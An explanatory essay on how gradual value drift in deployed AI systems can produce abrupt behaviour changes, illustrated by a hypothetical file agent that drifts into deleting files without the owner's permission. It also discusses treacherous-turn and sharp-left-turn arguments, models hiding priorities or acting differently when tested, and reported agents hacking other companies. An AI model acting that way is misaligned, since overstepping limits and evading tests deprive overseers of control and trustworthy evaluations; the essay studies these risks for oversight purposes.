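# Can gradual change in an AI system's values produce sudden changes in its behaviour?

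## How an AI system's values can change after release

Value drift is a cumulative change in what an AI system's choices favour. It comes from updates to the system's stored memory or to its weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine how it responds. Any system that keeps changing after release can drift. Developers and outside testers do much of their testing before release and rely on the results afterwards, so drift makes those results out of date. Periodic checks have a fair chance of catching the change early if behaviour changes as slowly as the values behind it. But if many small shifts in values can lead to an abrupt change in behaviour, even a good test result from last week may be a poor guide to how the system behaves today.

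Here, a system's values are the stable pattern in what it favours when two considerations conflict. A chess program that keeps giving up pawns for a quick attack values attack over material in this sense, which doesn't require it to feel anything about either. A preference counts as a value if it turns up across many situations and wordings, so one odd answer is noise.

Suppose a small company uses an agent, a language model with access to tools such as email and a file system, to keep its shared folders tidy. The owner tells it to delete duplicate files and to ask before deleting anything. At first the agent asks almost every time. The owner approves nearly every request, complains about the interruptions and praises the agent when it finishes a job. Each update based on that feedback makes the agent give slightly more weight to finishing tasks. After some months it gives more weight to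 finishing a task than to asking permission, though no single update caused the whole change.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a closely related case. Its thought experiment involves CodeBot, a coding assistant whose weights update on whatever satisfies users. People who push back against a refusal usually turn out to have a legitimate reason, so CodeBot comes to refuse less over thousands of conversations, without anyone having attacked it. Evidence from real systems is needed to establish whether they change this way, and how smoothly.

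### How a language model makes a choice

A language model is a neural network with billions of weights. In training, the network predicts the next word of a text, and a procedure compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. Later stages adjust the weights in a similar way, using human ratings or scores for completed tasks. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at one moment in training. Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to find when a change began.

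An ordinary model's weights stay the same while it answers, but its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text, vary from text to text. Two checkpoints with slightly different weights will produce slightly different activations on the same request, and researchers can compare these activations even when the answers are the same.

All this arithmetic ends in a score for every word, or piece of a word, in the model's vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a word at random in proportion to them. If word i has the score z_i, its probability is

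p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness enters. Say the file agent is down to two continuations, "ask" with a score of 2 and "delete" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1 it asks 73% of the time. At 0.25 it asks 98% of the time, and as the temperature approaches zero it always asks. The gap between the two scores is the margin, here 1. At a temperature of zero, someone who sees only the agent's choices cannot tell a margin of 1 from a margin of 0.01.

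Outsiders often cannot directly measure the margin of a leading commercial model. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature and returns no log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities that the formula gives). To estimate how close the model is to a different choice, outsiders have to ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer.

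### Changes to the weights

Most commercial models' weights do not change between releases. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a model in a chat that it did a good job has no effect on its weights, and that this is partly a safeguard, since bad actors could easily corrupt a model that updated on every piece of feedback. Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. Evaluators can therefore assume that the model they tested is the one people use, and *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* points out that some technical alignment research relies on the same assumption.

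Values can still change from one release to the next, because developers retrain periodically. How easily users can notice depends on how the models are named. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, each model ID refers to one fixed set of weights, and an updated version gets a new ID. OpenAI also offers fixed snapshots, but its model name "chat-latest" points to whatever model ChatGPT is using at the time. OpenAI updated the model behind that name on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also describe an update to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026 that kept the same name and was meant to make its answers easier to read and more natural in conversation. That update was about style, but a change in priorities could be released in the same way.

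A model's behaviour can change even when its weights stay fixed. Anthropic warns that the systems around a model, including the safety classifiers and the logic that samples words, can change and occasionally cause minor differences in what users see. A change in behaviour under the same model ID is therefore weak evidence that the model's values have changed.

A few products update their weights far more often. The best-described case is the coding tool Cursor, whose Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how they train the model on users' reactions to its suggestions. The team took between an hour and a half and two hours to release a new checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step. In their simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion,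 −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, the average reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model to show a suggestion when p exceeds 25% and otherwise to show nothing. Changing the rewards for accepted and rejected suggestions would change what the model's choices favour, and so change its values in the narrow sense.

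Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. The team collects billions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests for regressions and releases the result. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, and a quirk in the formula meant that it was not penalised for asking a question instead of attempting a risky edit. Composer came to ask more and edit less. The team writes that editing rates would have dropped "precipitously" without intervention, but they noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. This drift towards too much asking was in the opposite direction to the file agent's, but both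 happened because repeated updates followed an unintended flaw in the feedback.

Cursor's checkpoints still have to pass tests before users get them. Continuous learning without such tests, where a system's weights change as it works, was still largely limited to research in 2026. In January the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models. Research systems have since shown why developers might want it. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a service that trains an agent on stored records of its own runs while it continues to serve requests. On an adversarial test task, updating the weights carried over to new scenarios better than keeping the experience in the prompt, and the agent forgot less. *Cortex* (2026) also moves material from the prompt into lasting weight changes, so that experience can shape a model's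 reasoning without the system having to retrieve it first.

That convenience makes oversight harder, because there is no retrieved entry to inspect afterwards. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes updates as most dangerous when they are both opaque and unbounded, since an unbounded update can move the system arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that testers examined. It predicts that AI companies will keep such agents mostly in-house, at least while more readable methods are good enough for ordinary work and competitors don't pressure them to release the agents.

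### Changes to memory

An agent with frozen weights can still learn if it keeps notes. The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) puts both kinds of learning into one formula. After n updates an agent has weights θ_n and a stored state s_n, which holds its memories, its skills and anything else it retains outside the weights. New experience e_n then changes one or both:

(θ_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(θ_n, s_n, e_n)

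where U_n is the procedure that does the updating. With frozen weights, θ stays put and all the learning goes into s. The team tested 17 combinations of model and supporting software in that condition, on ladders of professional assignments where later levels build on earlier ones. The best, Claude Code with Opus 5, cleared 47.7% of the 600 levels. Learning from notes works, but on this evidence it is still patchy.

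Of the ways an AI system's values can change after release, stored memory is the one most users are likely to encounter. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* announces the feature as a public beta and reports that agents at the Japanese company Rakuten made 97% fewer first-pass errors with it. The memories are ordinary files. A log records which agent and session each one came from, and developers can roll back to an earlier version. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced a companion feature called dreaming, released as a research preview in May. Dreaming goes through past sessions and reorganises the stored memories between jobs. Anthropic's *Dreams* explains that by default this produces a separate store and leaves the original untouched, so developers can compare the two and discard the new one. A later technical reference from Anthropic adds an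 option to overwrite the original store.

ChatGPT has a feature of the same name on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a system that synthesises memories across hundreds of millions of users. Earlier versions mostly kept what users asked ChatGPT to remember, but according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, the new one works in the background and chooses what to keep.

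Most such notes are facts about a person or a job, but a fact can act as a priority once it is in the prompt. If the file agent stores "owner finds permission requests annoying", that sentence will be in its prompt each time it decides whether to delete something. Memory consolidation, the step in which an agent condenses many records into fewer summaries or rules, could turn a dozen such remarks into a standing rule not to ask for permission.

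Where an AI system's experience is stored determines how easily someone can find and remove it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes four places. Text in the current prompt is readable but lasts only for the session. Saved activations are compact but hard to inspect or edit fact by fact. Records in an external store can outlive the session, and a developer can revise them one at a time. Experience stored in the weights is spread across them, which makes it much harder to trace, expire or delete.

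Memory also lets a change pass between copies of a model. One company may run hundreds of copies at once, and if they read from the same store, an entry from one can influence all the others. Shared memory is already in use on a small scale. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives the example of several Claude Code agents working from one instruction file, and Anthropic lets developers attach a single memory store to many agents, some with write access and others with read-only access. An entry can also affect tasks unlike the one that produced it. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a rule that a coding agent learned while fixing boundary conditions can enter its prompts for quite different repairs through a shared global memory. Copies that directly share continuous weight updates mostly don't exist yet, although a frequently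 retrained model like Composer comes close, because feedback from some users alters the model that others receive.

### Update, internal state and behaviour

"The system changed" can refer to an update, to the internal state or to behaviour. An update alters the system's weights or memory. The internal state consists of the resulting weights and stored entries, and the activations they produce on a given text. Behaviour is what the system then does. Change at any of these levels can be gradual or sudden, and its pace at one level does not determine its pace at the others.

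A single new memory entry is a sudden update, but its effects may appear gradually over weeks if the agent retrieves it only on certain jobs. Small, regular updates might change the file agent's internal state smoothly for months while it keeps asking permission as before. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative conjectures that a mechanism behind safe behaviour could degrade badly while a model still passes most behavioural tests. Small updates might also reorganise the internal state abruptly, as when a model switches persona (the consistent character it presents) or when an agent reflects and merges many particular values into one broad principle. The researcher Richard Ngo calls this merging value systematization.

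Three questions help to sort the evidence on all this, whether it comes from an equation, a training run or a product failure.

An AI system's behaviour jumps when most of the change happens within a narrow part of the range over which its cause varies. Such a jump can loosely be called a phase transition, without implying a strict analogy with physics. Suppose a thousand equal updates take the file agent from asking 95% of the time to asking 5% of the time. Its behaviour jumped if most of the fall came within thirty of those updates, and changed gradually if the fall was spread over all thousand.

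An apparent jump in an AI system's behaviour may come from how the behaviour is measured. Testing only at each named release makes months of smooth drift look like a series of jumps. Strict scoring can have a similar effect. Suppose a job contains ten deletions and the agent passes only if it asks before every one. If its chance of asking each time falls from 99% to 90%, and the ten choices are independent, its pass rate falls from about 90% to 35%.

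A leading indicator is a measurable quantity that changes before the behaviour does. For the file agent, it might be a shrinking margin, or activations that gradually drift from those of the checkpoint that testers approved. Such a quantity is easier to find afterwards, when every checkpoint is available and the date of the change is known, than to use as a warning. An overseer would have to know in advance which quantity to watch, and it would have to change early enough to leave time to act.

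## The argument that gradual drift gives warning, and the arguments against it

It is natural to expect that a slowly drifting system will give plenty of warning before it does anything drastic. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Small updates make small changes to a system's values.
2. Small changes to its values make small changes to its behaviour.
3. People who monitor the system notice those changes.
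4. They then have time to correct it.

If all four steps hold for the file agent, its owner sees one unapproved deletion, then a few more, and gets the developer to restore an earlier version while the agent still asks for approval most of the time. But each step can fail even when the other three hold.

A tiny update can change a system's values a lot. For example, memory consolidation can turn scattered complaints into a standing rule. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes another case, in which an agent notices a conflict between two of its goals, such as being helpful and being harmless, and resolves it by ranking one above the other.

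The step from values to behaviour is easy to take for granted, because a smooth relation sounds like a gentle one. Let v measure how much more weight the agent gives to finishing a job than to asking first, and suppose that the share of jobs on which it deletes without asking is

b(v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−100v))

This curve has no breaks or corners. Yet as v goes from −0.05 to 0.05, b goes from 0.7% to 99.3%. Smoothness puts no limit on steepness. For that, the argument needs a stronger assumption, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition: for some constant L and any two values of v,

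|b(v₁) − b(v₂)| ≤ L |v₁ − v₂|

The curve above satisfies this condition, but only with an L of 25 or more, which is too large to be reassuring. If overseers knew that no update could move the rate of asking by more than 0.1 percentage points, they would know that a fall from 95% to 50% takes at least 450 updates, or about three months at the five-hour cycle of Cursor's Composer. Small updates alone don't guarantee such a limit. The steepness of a real system's curve depends partly on how randomly the system samples its answers. *Takes on takeoff* likewise argues that, in AI progress generally, continuous changes in computing power or investment can produce discontinuous jumps in a downstream measure, such as accuracy on some task.

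Monitoring can fail because behaviour changes slowly. Suppose testers give the file agent 100 requests a week, and its rate of asking falls from 90% by one percentage point a week. Chance typically moves each result by about three points, so a tester who compares each week with the week before may see nothing unusual for months. A comparison with the version approved at release would show a clear difference after about ten weeks. Testing more often also carries a risk. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that if a system learns from everything it does, the tests become part of its training, and it may learn to pass them instead of to be safe.

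People can also watch a change happen without recognising it as a failure. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes this happening to a whole society. In his scenario, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as higher profits or fewer reported crimes, and these goals gradually diverge from what people care about. Most people may never agree that something has gone wrong.

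Finally, a correct diagnosis can come too late. If the file agent deletes the only copy of the company's accounts, restoring the agent doesn't restore the accounts. Institutions add further delays. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and began hacking other companies in July. According to the paper, OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and outsiders learned only in August that things were worse than the first announcements implied. The paper doesn't attribute these incidents to value drift, but such delays would matter just as much if drift were the cause.

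### The case for expecting a warning

The best evidence that gradual drift gives warning would come from large numbers of decisions, where reviewers can find failures while they are still rare. Suppose the file agent has thousands of customers, its copies make a million deletion decisions a month in total, and reviewers read a random 1% of them. The chance of an unapproved deletion starts at one in a million and grows tenfold each month. After two months there are about 100 unapproved deletions a month, and the reviewers can expect to read one of them. After three months they can expect to read ten, while a single customer making 100 decisions a month would probably have seen none. The failure rate at that point is still only 0.1%, and it will take another two months to reach 10%.

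This works only if the copies fail at different times. Copies with the same weights do not fail independently. If the same event makes them all fail, such as a new entry in a shared memory store, the failure rate can go from zero to nearly 100% with no rare failures to find beforehand.

Saved checkpoints strengthen the case, because developers can return to the last version that behaved well and compare it with the current one. For agents whose weights update as they work, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests withholding each update until a monitor has approved the output behind it. It also warns that storing many snapshots might become prohibitively expensive, especially for an agent with a large memory. Under Anthropic's similar "Bumpers" plan, the company keeps substantial monitoring in place after release and returns to an earlier stage of development if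 it sees serious warning signs. The hypothesis is that a fairly small number of these rounds will probably produce a system that no longer shows such signs.

Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* gives conditions under which correction keeps up with failure. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, assuming that the system behaves well afterwards. Let k be the number of decisions the system makes before its developer can retrain it on what happened. Over T decisions, the goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-aligned system, within a constant multiple of

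ρk√T

The average loss per decision then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so making four times as many decisions halves it. The guarantee is useful only if ρk, the damage a system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. With good backups, an unapproved deletion might take the file agent's owner ten minutes to fix, and 300 of them before the next retraining would take 50 hours. Without backups, the loss from one deletion could exceed everything the agent ever saved.

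This bound has been proved for a simple class of learning problems with convex losses (roughly, bowl-shaped ones with no false bottoms), and Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar from neural networks. The argument also assumes that the training objective is right, which is a lot to assume when the concern is value drift. More training on Composer's flawed reward, for instance, would have made its drift worse. Christiano also doesn't think low stakes make the world safe. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, the situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes, none of them alarming.

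Christiano's better-known argument for continuity concerns capability. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he answers the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* warns that humanity will face its "first critical try" at aligning a powerful system without knowing which methods are robust. Christiano agrees that the critical try has to succeed, but argues that researchers can learn from earlier experiments and failures. Training constantly selects for impressive results, so it would tend to select against a system that hid its abilities. Before any system can do something extraordinary, others will have done something slightly less extraordinary. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* adds that the AI systems developers use as monitors would then be only slightly weaker than the systems they watch.

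All this makes it less likely that a system's abilities will surprise overseers, but it is much less informative about whether the system's priorities have moved. Christiano also grants that an AI catastrophe could well be an abrupt "coup", and that there may be no fire alarm before it. *What failure looks like* explains how gradual progress could end that way. Systems that seek influence make themselves useful while they are weak, because being useful gains them influence. Once society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together, their incentives change and they stop cooperating. Small failures may occur earlier, but if developers are good at fixing those, there may be no medium-sized ones to prompt a larger response. For example, the developer of the file agent might block deletions in every folder that someone complains about. Complaints would fall, but the agent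 would still put finishing its task above asking before it deletes files.

By November 2026 Christiano also doubted the last two steps. He said in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough to notice when things started to go wrong and respond appropriately. If so, specialists could recognise a warning without the problem being corrected. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him telling an audience in Toronto that researchers had already seen roughly what they might expect to see "shortly before something really bad".

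### Sudden behaviour without drifting values

The best-known arguments for sudden change are mostly about capability or strategy, though people often cite them as if they were about drift. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the treacherous turn in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A weak AI system whose goals conflict with ours does best by cooperating, since its developers would shut it down if it misbehaved. When it becomes strong enough to succeed, it stops cooperating without warning. Suppose that cooperating is worth C by the system's own lights, successful defiance is worth G, and failed defiance is worth nothing. If q is its chance of success, defiance pays once

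q > C/G

The chance q can rise smoothly for years while behaviour stays perfect, and then behaviour reverses as q passes C/G, even though the system's values never change. Drift could contribute by raising G, which lowers the threshold, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on drift. It does require the system to be a capable planner. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) restricts a related worry to systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion, and that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The file agent could drift into bad habits without being such a system.

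In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares describes the "sharp left turn". He expects that some AI system will at some point become highly competent far outside the situations it trained on, and that its good behaviour will not carry over. In his example, a fictional team trains a system to let designated characters remove it from video games, hoping it will also let its operators shut it down. The training works in the games, but once the system can reason well about the wider world, its willingness to be shut down collapses there while its skills keep working.

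Soares argues that the asymmetry arises because systems learn the same lessons about thinking accurately from many different tasks, so training pulls them towards competence. He sees no comparably strong pull towards the goals that developers want. His main analogy is human evolution, in which natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants but produced humans who invented condoms.

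Christiano considers natural selection a weak analogy for AI training, because developers can shape training deliberately, and he prefers the comparison with breeding animals for friendliness. He also sees no need for one big leap from low to high intelligence, since developers can keep training a system as it improves. A commenter on Soares's post asks why scientific skill and the coherent pursuit of goals should arrive together, even if they share a deep structure. Matter and energy are also the same at a deep level, but learning to harness energy did not let anyone create matter in bulk. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* sets out the case that alignment generalises farther than capability, and traces part of the disagreement to how much supervision each side imagines. On that reading, an agent that learns from its work with nobody checking the updates is closer to what Soares fears than a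 model that developers retrain and test.

None of this requires values to drift slowly through accumulated updates. The Longterm Wiki, summarising a later refinement of Soares's argument, distinguishes how a system's capabilities generalise from how its goals generalise, and the goals can generalise badly the first time the system meets a new situation.

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt makes a more general argument, so it applies more easily to drift. *More Is Different for AI* (2022) borrows a phrase from the physicist Philip Anderson to argue that quantitative changes can have qualitative effects. A little uranium does nothing special, but enough of it packed closely together starts a nuclear chain reaction. Steinhardt was writing mainly about what happens as AI systems grow, but the argument could also apply to the weight a system gives to finishing a task, since that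 is a quantity too. The examples show that such effects are possible but not that they are common, since most small changes in most quantities have small effects. Anyone applying the argument to an AI system has to say at what point a small change would have a large effect.

Deliberate concealment is a separate cause of sudden changes in behaviour. A system that hides its priorities may have acquired them gradually, abruptly or during its original training, but overseers see a jump when it stops hiding them. More frequent behavioural tests wouldn't help much, because the system chooses its answers with the tests in mind. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's remark that AI systems can realise they are being tested and are already adjusting their behaviour. A model's behaviour can also differ between tests and ordinary use without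 deceit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how a model could learn to be more cautious with the formal, systematic questions that testers tend to ask. Christiano thinks researchers can study deliberate deception experimentally before it becomes dangerous.

### What would count against each side

If gradual drift gives warning, reviewers of a drifting system should find rare failures before common ones. The argument would be weakened if a system with many copies, frequent tests and complete logs changed most of its behaviour between two consecutive tests, and a later search of the logs found no earlier rise in failures. One such case would show that warning can fail to appear even under good conditions, and several would mean that overseers shouldn't rely on it. Composer supports the argument, since its developers caught the drift in time.

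It is harder to say what would count as evidence against the pessimists. Soares doesn't count a model's skill at answering moral questions as much evidence either way, and concedes that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his view, and so could systems that pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he can't say in advance which thresholds. The worry about drift is easier to test. Researchers could update many systems over long periods while keeping their abilities roughly constant, and check whether behaviour keeps changing in proportion to the measured change in values, including on tasks that don't look like tests. If it still did after large drifts, there would be much less reason to expect drift to cause sudden changes. This result wouldn't affect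 Bostrom's and Soares's arguments, since neither depends on drift.

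## How a slow change in priorities reverses a choice

The simplest place for a small change to have a large effect is a tie between two options. Suppose the file agent scores "ask" and "delete" by adding up several considerations, each multiplied by a priority, which is how much that consideration counts. Let c_k be the priority of consideration k, and let x_k be how well an option serves it. The margin in favour of asking is

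m = Σ_k c_k [x_k(ask) − x_k(delete)]

Say that only two considerations matter, the owner's consent and finishing the job. Asking fully serves the first and deleting fully serves the second. If consent starts with a priority of 10 and loses 0.2 a week, while finishing starts at 2 and gains 0.2 a week, the margin after t weeks is

m = (10 − 0.2t) − (2 + 0.2t) = 8 − 0.4t

The two priorities are equal, at 6, in week 20. An agent that always takes the higher-scoring option asks every time before then and never asks afterwards, although the update in week 20 is no larger than the one in week 1. The switch is sudden because the agent's choice depends only on which option scores higher, however small the difference.

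Researchers with access to a language model's scores can measure a margin and push it across zero, even though the model has no tidy list of priorities. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, did this with Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. Their prompts told the model to maximise points by picking 1, 2 or 3, and attached a feeling of pain to picking 3 or of pleasure to picking 2. On average the score for 2 exceeded the score for 3 by 1.25, which gives 2 a 78% chance of being picked if those are the only two options. They then altered the model's activations along a direction that separates the pleasure prompts from the pain prompts. Pushes of up to 2 units barely moved the margin, but a push of 200 units towards pain took it to −0.31, so the model favoured 3 over 2. The same push two layers earlier moved the margin the other way. A steady internal change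 therefore need not move the margin steadily, and the straight line in the file agent's example is a simplification.

### Adding chance

A model that samples its words sometimes takes the lower-scoring option. With two options, the temperature formula reduces to

P(violation) = 1 / (1 + exp(m/T))

where a violation is a deletion without asking. This is the logit model of choice, which is much older than language models. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that the relative odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is on offer, and formulas of this kind satisfy that condition. The economist Daniel McFadden, who shared the 2000 Nobel prize in economics for work on choices between distinct options, developed the logit model as a way to analyse what people choose. In that version, each option's value includes a random term, and P is the chance that the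 random terms outweigh the margin.

For the file agent, the formula gives these rates:

| Week | Margin | Violations at T = 1 | Violations at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.03% | below 0.001% |
| 5 | 6 | 0.25% | below 0.001% |
| 10 | 4 | 1.8% | below 0.001% |
| 15 | 2 | 12% | below 0.001% |
| 19 | 0.4 | 40% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 21 | −0.4 | 60% | 98% |
| 30 | −4 | 98% | above 99.999% |

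The priorities change at the same speed in both columns, but the violation rate rises from 1.8% to 98% in 20 weeks at T = 1 and in two weeks at T = 0.1. If the margin falls by r a week, the rate takes about 4.4T/r weeks to rise from 10% to 90%, which here is 11 weeks at T = 1 and just over one week at T = 0.1.

At T = 1, the early rates can also be used to predict when the choice will reverse. The logarithm of the odds of asking equals m/T, so it falls in a straight line even while the violation rate curves upwards. It is 6 in week 5 and 4 in week 10, and a line through those two points reaches zero, which means even odds, in week 20. The prediction fails if the drift speeds up or a later event shifts the margin all at once.

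### What a thousand tests would catch

Suppose testers give the agent 1,000 independent requests at T = 1. In week 0 they have a 28% chance of seeing any violations. They can expect two or three in week 5 and about 18 in week 10. Users who make a million requests a day would see about 335 violations a day in week 0, 2,500 in week 5 and 18,000 in week 10. Some violations occur from the beginning, but their number grows by about half every week. By week 10 this growth gives both groups a clear warning, ten weeks before the agent prefers deleting to asking.

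At T = 0.1 the same testers would probably see nothing until week 18. While violations are rare, P is close to exp(−m/T), so the first one among N requests tends to appear when m has fallen to about T ln N. The time left before the choice reverses is then

T ln N / r

The warning time is 1.7 weeks for 1,000 requests and 3.5 weeks for a million. It only doubles because it grows with the logarithm of the number of requests, and halving the temperature cancels that gain.

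The argument that rare failures come before common ones is therefore right about this model, but it doesn't establish how long before. Weekly tests at T = 1 leave months to act, whereas at T = 0.1 the whole change could easily happen between two monthly tests.

### What makes the reversal sharper

The temperature a developer sets is only part of the noise in a model's choices, because training can make those choices more or less decisive before any sampling takes place. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good answers but charges a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model's probabilities. As *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) derives, the best achievable policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to

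a(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where a(y) is its original probability and r(y) its reward. The strength of the penalty thus plays the part of a temperature. If the original model was evenly split between two answers and one earns 0.5 more reward, training to the optimum gives that answer a probability of 62% when β is 1 and 99.3% when β is 0.1. Should the reward later come to favour the other answer by the same amount, retraining would reverse those figures.

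Real training doesn't always reach the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the model cannot represent the ideal distribution, a small β pushes it to put nearly all its probability on a few valid answers. This prediction is qualitative, but it also suggests that a model sampling at a nominal temperature of 1 may choose as if T were much lower.

Some measurements fit this. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, put four OpenAI models through 30 sessions of 90 gambles each and fitted a version of the logit model to their choices. The estimated noise fell with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, and the two newest models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, chose more consistently than people did. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language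 models*, found five more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, that took a gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. GPT-4o mini, however, gambled about half the time even when the gamble had the lower expected value. It is also easier to choose consistently between sums of money than to decide consistently whether to ask permission, so these figures may understate the noise in choices like the file agent's.

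Voting makes the reversal more sudden, even when the individual answers are noisy. Suppose the file agent draws 25 independent answers at T = 1 and follows the majority. If the chance that each answer is a violation rises from 30% to 70%, the chance that the majority are violations rises from 1.7% to 98%. With voting, nearly all of the change happens between about weeks 18 and 22, rather than over weeks 10 to 30 as it would with a single answer.

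*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) recommends lower temperatures for safety-critical deployments and voting for high-stakes decisions. Both reduce violations as long as the margin favours asking. But in a drifting system they also remove the scattered violations that would have shown the margin shrinking, and once the margin has changed sign they make violations more common. Recording every vote, rather than only the winning answer, would preserve most of the warning.

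Long tasks have a different effect. If each step carries an independent chance p of a violation, the chance of at least one in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A 100-step job has a 3% chance of containing a violation in week 0, 22% in week 5 and 84% in week 10, when the rate per step is still only 1.8%. The chance reaches 50% by week 8, although at any single step the agent prefers asking until week 20. The chance also rises somewhat faster for the whole job than for a single step, taking about eight weeks instead of eleven to go from 10% to 90%, but the main effect of long tasks is that violations become likely earlier. Where a single wrong deletion is enough to cause harm, this is a real change in risk and not an artefact of strict scoring.

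### Why varied requests smooth it out

So far every request has had the same margin. In practice the file agent might have a large margin for the company's tax records and a small one for a folder called "old stuff". Suppose the margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 around the average of 8 − 0.4t. Then even at a temperature of zero, the agent has stopped asking on 2.3% of requests by week 10, 16% by week 15 and half by week 20. The agent's choice on each request reverses in a single step, but these reversals happen in different weeks, so the share of requests on which it doesn't ask rises gradually.

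Variation of this kind seems large. Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, collected 366,120 forced choices from eight models at temperature zero, many of them between values such as security and personal freedom. When Lee repeated a sample of the prompts three or four weeks later, the models made the same choice 91.7% to 98.6% of the time. But when Lee tested each conflict in five versions that kept the stakes and changed the story, all five choices agreed in only 57.4% to 69.2% of cases. The model wrote each story itself, so some versions may have posed a different dilemma. Even so, a model whose margins were far from zero in every version would have made the same choice across versions much more often. As a model's priorities drifted, its choices in different versions of the same conflict would probably reverse at different times.

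Larsen found a similar pattern in refusals. The study gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, running each request 20 times across four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of requests got the same kind of response in every run. The unstable requests were concentrated in borderline areas: 89% of those about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. The copyright requests would therefore be more useful for detecting drift early, since a model with a strong preference for one kind of response to self-harm requests could lose much of that preference without changing its answer.

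The same unevenness makes it harder to compare a small test with a large deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated a separate probability of bad behaviour, p_i, for each query. The chance of at least one failure across n queries is then 1 − ∏(1 − p_i), and a few queries with high p_i often account for most of it. They fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extended it to predict the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, their forecast of misuse was within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

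One of their experiments resembles the file agent's situation. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up an assistant for a particular job, and asked it two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. A probability above 50% for the bad option means the margin has changed sign under that prompt. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. Testers can therefore estimate the smallest margins without having seen one reversed. But the forecasts assume that later queries resemble the tested ones, and they apply to a fixed model, so testers would have to measure again after an update.

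### Why a shared factor makes choices reverse together

Behaviour across varied requests changes gradually only if the margins are widely spread compared with each change that affects them all. In week 10, at temperature zero, the file agent's margins average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, so it skips asking on 2.3% of requests. If a new entry in its memory then lowers every margin by 8, the average becomes −4, and the next morning the agent skips asking on 97.7% of requests. Twenty weeks of drift would have lowered the margins by the same amount, but the overseers would have seen the agent stop asking first on the requests with the smallest margins.

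Stored preferences can act as such a shared factor. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), Dabas, Jeong and colleagues gave agents five or six memories about a user's private life, then an unrelated professional task. For example, one user liked to skim novels, and the task was to merge a large product catalogue, which called for a thorough check rather than a quick one. Across eight models, memories that expressed a bias such as impatience or thrift moved 38% to 83% of the critical settings towards a worse value, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories.

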